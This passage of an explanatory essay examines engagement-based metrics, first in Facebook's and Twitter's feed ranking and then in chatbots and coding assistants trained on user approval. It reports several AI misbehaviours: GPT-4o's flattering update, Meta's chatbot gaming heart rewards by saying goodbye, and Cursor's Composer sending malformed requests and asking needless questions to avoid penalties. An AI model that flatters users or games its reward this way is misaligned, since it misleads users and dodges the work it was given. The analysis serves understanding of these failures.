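Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The extra weight on emoji reactions dated from 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, and an angry face counted as much as a heart. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it signals a stronger impression than a like does.

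Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, such as a comment or a share. Facebook used the answers to adjust the weights it gave to different relationships.

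The points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth 480,000 likes, before any adjustment for relationships. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so Peretti was not neutral, but a team of Facebook data scientists took up his complaint in a memo.

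Internal research found mixed effects. As Zuckerberg had predicted, people spent less time on Facebook. The decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more daily users. People found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. Researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

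Political parties adapted to the formula, which is an example of adversarial failure. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported one Polish party's social media team's estimate that the change had raised the party's share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

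The evidence is mixed on whether Facebook should have foreseen this. One staff member warned that the extra weight on emoji reactions could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. But James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, and that its platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

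### What Facebook changed and what it refused to change

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a component that raised a post's ranking if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its influence on posts about civic and health topics helped limit the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

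Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other topics. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

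The company also reduced the weight of emoji reactions. By September 2020 they were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short note on the Post's report. That cut is poor evidence of the company's priorities, since even a company that cared only about engagement would have had no reason to refuse it.

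Stepanov's memo is much more revealing, because Zuckerberg had heard that a change could reduce harm and made its launch depend on engagement. He may still have believed that MSI measured what people found meaningful, as it was supposed to, and thought he was protecting users by refusing to lower it, but by 2020 the surveys and memos had given the company good reason to doubt the measure. The memo is also a subordinate's account of a meeting, and Gizmodo, which published some of the ranking documents, calls them a fragmented view of the company's work.

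A mistake therefore explains the 2018 launch fairly well. Facebook accepted a fall in the time people spent on the site, and a company interested only in hours of use would not have accepted that. The 2020 decision is harder to explain unless Facebook preferred engagement.

### What Twitter's users thought of their feed

The public learned of Facebook's surveys through leaks, but outside researchers can also survey a platform's users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and judged what emotions the writer expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they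 wanted to see tweets like it.

The comparison with the chronological feed helps separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices about whom to follow. The table shows the average difference between the two feeds, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the writer expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the writer expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
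| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one.

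The last two rows show stated preferences. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, which suggests the algorithm did reasonably well on subjects other than politics. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed increased time spent on the site, so a team looking only at that figure would have missed the problem with politics.

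The researchers also predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their feeds for retention and that people would return to what makes them feel good. This was their only main prediction that failed. Readers reported more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore favour views that users already agree with.

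The small pool of tweets may be partly responsible, since about half of them came from the engagement ranking and polite tweets from opponents may have been rare. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, but it added the researchers' judgement about hostility to what users had asked for.

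The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. The effects on readers' opinions may also fade. An earlier experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds found no significant effect on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months.

The audit contains no evidence about what Twitter's managers believed. But a small academic team found the gap between engagement and stated preferences using a browser extension and 806 paid volunteers. If Twitter didn't know about the gap, it could have found out by running the same survey on far more people.

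### What Meta's executives said in court

Lawsuits have brought out internal documents and sworn testimony about motives. In the Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube in early 2026, Mark Lanier, the lawyer for the young woman suing the companies, questioned Zuckerberg about Meta's goals for Instagram and showed the jury documents in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) describes these figures as "milestones" projecting future use, while Fortune (2026) calls them aims. The difference matters because a company can forecast higher use without telling anyone to increase it.

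Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals to increase the time people spent on it. In court, he said that the company once had such goals but replaced them with a focus on "utility and value". Good Morning America reports that Lanier also produced a 2016 email from Zuckerberg about raising time spent by 12% over three years, and that Zuckerberg replied, "we changed that".

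Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable, and said he assumed that people do more of something if it is useful to them. Lanier asked whether addiction might also make people do more of something. Zuckerberg conceded that it could, but didn't think this applied to Instagram. So he understood how the proxy could fail, and the dispute is about whether he had good reason to think it wasn't failing there. Lanier later showed him an internal document that listed disrupted sleep among the "known negative effects" of more screen time.

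Meta's executives also disputed the motive. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that it was "not good for the company, over the long run" to profit from decisions that harm people's well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). Zuckerberg said that teenagers brought in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Mosseri's point resembles the argument of Bing's researchers, but it depends on people leaving a service that harms them, and habit or the fear of missing out can keep them there. Zuckerberg's figure leaves out what teenagers are worth to Meta if they stay on as adults. The companies also argued that the woman's difficulties began with a troubled home life and that she used their platforms to cope.

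The jury found the companies negligent, meaning that they had failed to take reasonable care, which a company can do by mistake. But the jurors also recommended punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud, so they evidently saw something worse than carelessness. ABC News reports that the judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and that Meta and YouTube then appealed. Their lawyers had repeatedly raised a law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post, while the woman's lawyers had concentrated on design features such as autoplay.

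Also in June, a federal judge denied Meta's motion to dismiss a suit in which 29 states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to Mion (2026) in *Judge lets states pursue claims*. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true. The trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety and had focused on how often and how long people used its products. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people when they aren't using its products, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

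Mosseri defended the company's record and objected to a lawyer's emphasis on how few people used a feature that encouraged young users to take breaks, according to the Associated Press's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Low use of an optional feature is ambiguous evidence, because few teenagers may have wanted breaks or Meta may have had little reason to make the feature prominent.

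### The settlement and Meta's rivals

Eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, an average of less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms, which needed a court's approval. Users under 18 would have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. They would no longer see the number of likes on posts and could choose a feed without personalised ranking. An independent auditor would monitor the changes.

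News From The States reports that Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said Meta had "intentionally exploited kids for profit". Meta said the settlement built on its long-standing efforts to support teenagers and their parents. The case ended before the jury could decide which account was right.

The agreement also points to competition as an explanation. Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. The daily limit will also fall from two hours to one if other platforms agree to similar terms. These conditions could save Meta billions of dollars, but they also reflect a real difficulty. If teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram move to TikTok, Meta loses their attention and they may gain very little. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, all the phone time that people saved by leaving Instagram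 went to other apps. A company may therefore be reluctant to act alone, even if it knows that its signal is a poor guide to value and wants to do better.

### Would a well-meaning platform do better?

A platform with no advertisers and no interest in profit would still mostly see clicks, comments and time spent, so it would still lack information about what users value. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes a platform of this kind, and in the model the platform still harms its users if it judges success by how long they stay. If a charity had run Facebook in 2018, it might also have decided that comments were a sign of meaningful contact, and political parties would still have learned to provoke comments.

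Well-meaning designers can't reliably guess what is good for users either. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were meant to. A team that relied on its own sense of what was good for users would probably make many mistakes too, and without measurements it would be slow to discover them.

This argument explains how platforms come to use bad measures better than it explains why they keep them. Companies look harder for errors that cost them money. Suppose a platform's metrics contain 50 errors that raise revenue and 50 that lower it. Staff fix 40 of the errors that lower revenue but only 10 of those that raise it. Of the 50 errors that remain, 40 favour the company, even though nobody set out to exploit users. Bing's researchers did investigate an error that had raised revenue by 30%, but the search results were obviously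 broken. A change that fills a feed with slightly angrier posts and brings 1% more comments would attract much less suspicion.

A company can also adopt the wrong signal in good faith, then acquire a motive for keeping it once its targets and revenue depend on it. Facebook's record fits this pattern better than it fits either explanation alone. The company had survey evidence in 2018 that many users thought their feeds had become worse, and two years later its chief executive still would not accept a material loss of MSI to fix them. A better measure of user value would be enough for a company that was only mistaken, but not for one that treats engagement as a condition of every launch.

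## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Facebook used comments and reactions to decide which existing posts people saw, and a chatbot company can use the same kind of signal to change what its product writes. OpenAI, Meta and two makers of coding assistants have published accounts of doing this, including some failures. The companies chose what to disclose, and only OpenAI's account has had much scrutiny from reporters.

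### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes in the update affected ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they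 may have caused the problem.

An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can favour flattery together. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the ratings model makes up 30% of the reward and the primary signal the rest, the frank answer still wins by 7.1 to 6.9. Now suppose that better memory lets the chatbot mention the user's past successes in the flattering answer, which adds 0.3 to that answer's total. With the primary signal alone, the frank answer would still win by 8 to 6.3. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 7.1, and training starts to favour flattery.

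OpenAI's prepared tests and its A/B test both looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the A/B test compared a handful of candidate versions. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

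Users also returned more often with this update, although a bad update might have been expected to put them off. Several of the favourable measures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because someone who enjoys flattery may press thumbs-up, prefer the flattering answer in a comparison and come back more often.

The only warning came from people who read the answers. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was over the top. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

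Managers had to weigh favourable numbers against an impression. A test for sycophancy might have settled the matter, but OpenAI's launch process did not include one. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Users complained as soon as the update was released. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reason the public disliked a model that users in the A/B test had preferred is unclear. One possible reason is that a compliment can seem sincere to the person who gets it until they learn that others got similar ones.

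In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This makes the thumbs data the most likely cause. But none of these accounts compares HH with the same model trained without the new signal, so the size of the signal's effect is unknown.

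The new signal does not seem to have been the only cause. OpenAI had released GG, the version it went back to, in late March, before it added that signal. Yet Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG anyway because an earlier version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

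OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when A/B results were good. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, though it also watched whether they returned. Commercial pressure continued, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer and safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

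Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026, and that some of them protested. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The protesting users had chosen GPT-4o and said they wanted it, so their revealed and stated preferences agreed. The case for withdrawing it therefore has to rest on what they would endorse on reflection, or on how their lives were going.

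### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, but only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to these hearts (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis controlled for a few other differences between users, such as how many prompts they wrote on the first day, but it cannot show that getting more hearts makes people stay.

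Next, the team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. A tenth of the million training examples had hearts, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic, which gave the model enough positive cases to learn from. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

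The team then checked whether these predictions matched live behaviour. They had ten versions of the chatbot, which Meta had already compared in A/B tests, answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. The correlation between these averages and the changes in real hearts was 0.95. A company could therefore estimate how a new version would affect hearts before any user saw it. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to win hearts, so the result does not show whether the predictions would remain as accurate for a chatbot trained to do so.

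For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of the model, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three also used a helpfulness score with a weight of 0.7 and a safety score with a weight of 0.3, both learned from trained annotators. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest combined score. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

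| Outcome | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and 28% at the higher one. Meta puts the falls in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. With the type of reward model Meta used, the gap between two scores can be converted into the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. If the published scores use that scale, the larger drop, from 1.53 to 1.28, means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. This moderate loss affects replies in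 general, while the gain is fewer than 300 extra hearts per million replies.

A team that judged the live test by hearts alone would have launched the version with the higher weight. Han and colleagues saw its drawbacks because they also scored helpfulness separately and read the answers. The replies had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length had hardly changed. Hearts had increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

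The reward model's predictions about hearts held up. Its predicted rate rose by 18% and 33%, and the real increases of 9.7% and 28% are compatible with those figures within the margins of error. The problem was that a heart is a poor measure of whether an answer helped. This differs from the over-optimisation experiments with a "gold" model, where the proxy's score diverged from the judgement it was trained to predict.

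### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart as a thank-you when they leave a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Good conversations tend to end with both a farewell and a heart, but a farewell in the middle of a conversation does not make the conversation good. This is a causal failure, like the pop-up that brings in comments without making a video more helpful.

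Training for hearts also discouraged replies that keep a conversation open. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did. When a user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye every time. Goodbyes were most common when the prompt was unclear, perhaps because there was no obviously helpful answer to give instead.

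The lower weight seems to have made the reward hacking milder without removing it. In Han and colleagues' data, the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled, and in one example from that version, a user says hello and the chatbot answers that it was nice chatting. Han and colleagues nevertheless reported no visible reward hacking at this weight, because the chatbot did not say goodbye over and over.

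They suggest a different way to combine the scores but leave it for later work. When a developer adds the scores for hearts and helpfulness together, an unhelpful farewell can still score well because it is very likely to get a heart. The developer could instead require a high helpfulness score first and use hearts only to choose among the answers that pass. A farewell would then do well only when the user was ready to leave.

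HH prolonged conversations too much, while Meta's chatbot ended them too quickly. Training on approval therefore does not always lengthen use. The effect depends largely on when people tend to press the button.

### A chatbot designed for engagement

Another team at Meta made engagement its stated goal. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They judged each release by *breadth*, which is how regularly the average user was active during a week-long test, and *depth*, which is the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters at all. Meta does not disclose how it measures the amount of engagement.

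A week of engagement data doesn't directly show which replies a model should improve, so the team needed a score for each reply. They asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging and trained reward models to predict the choice. The reward models' scores were a proxy for annotators' judgments, which were a proxy for engagement, which was itself a proxy for user value. The A/B tests could show whether higher scores led to more engagement, but none of the published results measures whether more engagement benefited users.

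Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Only version 12 did not increase engagement, with breadth almost unchanged and depth down 2.9%.

The offline tests contained a warning. The team measured each version's *win rate*, or how often the reward model rated its reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and staff. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably.

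In response, they decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65% and ideally be about 60%. They also treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning, even if both numbers look acceptable. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement recovered. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8%, the most of any release.

Companies rarely treat a very high score as a reason for caution, but the theory of over-optimisation supports doing so. The evidence for the exact number is much weaker because it comes from one failed release. The cause of that failure is also uncertain. The researchers point to excessive emojis in version 12, but emoji use had also risen sharply in version 11, which did very well.

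The reward models also went out of date quickly as the chatbot and its users changed. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in December's live chats only 51% of the time, close to chance. The team therefore kept collecting new judgements. They also found that training on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on older prompts.

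The cap keeps errors in the reward model from reducing engagement, but it does not protect users when more engagement is bad for them. If a new version made lonely people more dependent on a character and they chatted for longer, its win rate could be an ideal 60% and its A/B results would look excellent. The team also tracked other qualities, including safety, needless refusals and preachiness, and several improved, but none of them shows whether people were glad of the time they spent.

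### What a thumbs-up records besides quality

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or another message within ten minutes. They decided not to use these predictions as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

Feedback often comes late. Suppose someone asks for help with a holiday, and the chatbot asks about the budget before writing a good itinerary. The user gives a thumbs-up to the itinerary but not to the question that made it possible. A model trained on those clicks will favour long answers over questions.

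People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model learns to give higher scores to pleasantries and flattery. Heart reactions in Meta AI had the same bias, and Nie and colleagues connect it with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

Some activities get a higher share of positive reactions than others. If romantic role-play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while image requests get equal numbers of each, a reward model can predict most reactions from the activity alone. It may then score a dull romantic reply above an excellent picture.

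A user's reaction to a reply may also reflect earlier parts of the conversation. A user delighted by five answers may approve of a mediocre sixth, and a reward model trained on such reactions can learn to predict approval from signs of the user's mood in earlier messages rather than from the quality of the latest reply.

The heart experiment revealed two further biases. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes scored valid refusals too low. Removing unsafe examples from the training data helped only a little, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Users did give hearts to answers they thought were correct, but they could reward only the accuracy they recognised.

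Nie and colleagues still found a limited use for predictions of whether users will click thumbs-up or send another message. These predictions help choose which of several replies to a prompt becomes a training example, while annotators' preferences remain the main guide. The predictions are still biased, but the training optimises for them less strongly.

Correcting the reward model does not always correct the chatbot's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers deleted every emoji before the reward model scored a reply, so emojis could not affect the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages in its training prompts. A developer who saw only this increase might have wrongly blamed users' reactions.

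### Coding assistants and accepted suggestions

Coding assistants suggest code as a programmer types, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. Programmers accept a suggestion before they know whether it works, and they may delete it a minute later. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although it seems better than a heart because accepted code has to work.

GitHub originally optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. In an invented example, one model makes 100 suggestions of 5 characters and programmers accept 60, which saves 300 characters of typing. Another makes 30 suggestions of 60 characters and programmers accept 9, which saves 540 characters, but its acceptance rate is half as high.

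GitHub therefore also began counting how many accepted characters stay in the code. A new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Acceptance rate can favour short suggestions, but counting characters can favour long ones. An early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, though GitHub does not say which part of the reward was responsible. The company added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

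Acceptance also depends on the developer and the timing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions were accepted more often by developers who had accepted more in the past, and after longer pauses between suggestions. Acceptance may therefore rise because the mix of users changed or the timing improved, even if the code is no better.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model directly on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

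0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code. In September 2025, Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before with a fifth fewer interruptions. This is a good example of users' reactions improving a product, provided the model did not also stay silent when people most needed help.

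Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that does longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can release a retrained version every five hours. In an A/B test reported in March 2026, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users were 3.1% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

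Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. To open files or run commands, it has to send correctly formed requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded examples with malformed requests, so the model learned to send a malformed request when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of success and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The expected reward for the edit is −0.2, so asking a question, which scores 0, gives a higher expected reward even if the user's request was clear.

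A score of zero for doing nothing was useful in autocomplete, where making no suggestion is often best, but it gave Composer a way to avoid work. Cursor noticed when its monitoring showed that Composer was editing code far less often. The company changed the reward and began counting broken requests as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get things done, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible when the user can see the failure, such as a missing edit. It is less convincing for a hidden security flaw, which might stay in the code for months while counting as a success. The ChatGPT users in the A/B test were also real people, and they preferred HH.

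GitHub uses reinforcement learning to train a newer Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades suggested edits against written criteria, not from users' reactions. Staff revise the criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub uses the rates at which people accept and hide suggestions to decide which version to release, and these rates can reveal some mistakes that the grader misses.

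Acceptance and hiding rates did not capture everything developers cared about. GitHub's April 2025 release raised acceptance by 10% and cut hiding by 17.5%, but it also showed 17.9% more suggestions. Developers complained that there were too many, and in May GitHub released a version that showed 18.8% fewer. Other developers wanted more suggestions, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

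### Shopping assistants and clicks

Training on clicks does not always produce visible harm. Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, uses a language model to suggest searches and updates it daily with rewards based on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that in a 30-day test the system raised orders by 10.3% and the share of users who came back within seven days by 3.7%. An order is stronger evidence of value than a click because it costs the buyer money, although people sometimes regret or return purchases.

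A team at Alibaba's international business took the opposite approach for a shopping chatbot that suggests follow-up questions. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, had too few clicks to train a reliable model of them. They also argue that a suggestion can attract clicks even if it is misleading or the chatbot cannot answer it. They started with examples that users had clicked, then trained on a different reward:

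reward = answerability × factuality × information gain

A language model scores all three. The reward is the product of these scores, so a tempting suggestion that scores zero for factuality gets no reward. If the scores were added instead, the other two could make up for the zero, much as high scores elsewhere made up for the farewells' losses at Meta.

Their final version raised orders by 8.5% and page views in the chat by 6.8% compared with another version trained by reinforcement learning, apparently on the same quality scores. The gains therefore do not show that quality scores work better than clicks. Testing that would require running two assistants on the same site, one trained on each reward, and counting returned goods as well as orders.

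## Whether rewarding approval causes flattery and manipulation

Thumbs data are the likeliest cause of the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has never published a comparison with the same model trained without them. The general claim that rewarding approval produces flattery therefore needs other evidence. It combines three claims:

- People approve more of answers that flatter them or agree with them.
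- A reward model trained on people's judgements gives such answers higher scores.
- Training a chatbot to raise those scores makes it more sycophantic.

The evidence for the first two is fairly good, although the preference for agreement is often small. Researchers disagree most about the third.

### How much people favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in data that Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of answers and picked the more helpful one. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of these pairs by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used the features to predict the crowdworkers' choices and were right for 71.3% of pairs held out from the analysis, about as accurate as a reward model with 52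 billion parameters.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

The 2023 analysis did not separate sycophancy from agreeing with users who are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three collections of human comparisons. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

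| Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user, for Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, for the Community Alignment project | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was two equally agreeable answers. Where the answers differed, much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right, so these data do not support the idea that people generally want flattery. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its visitors favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Of the three groups, they are the most like ordinary users pressing thumbs-up. However, the two answers on that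 site usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may sometimes have won for other reasons.

### Asking a chatbot about a quarrel

Flattery might do the most harm in personal advice, and researchers can vary it deliberately in experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

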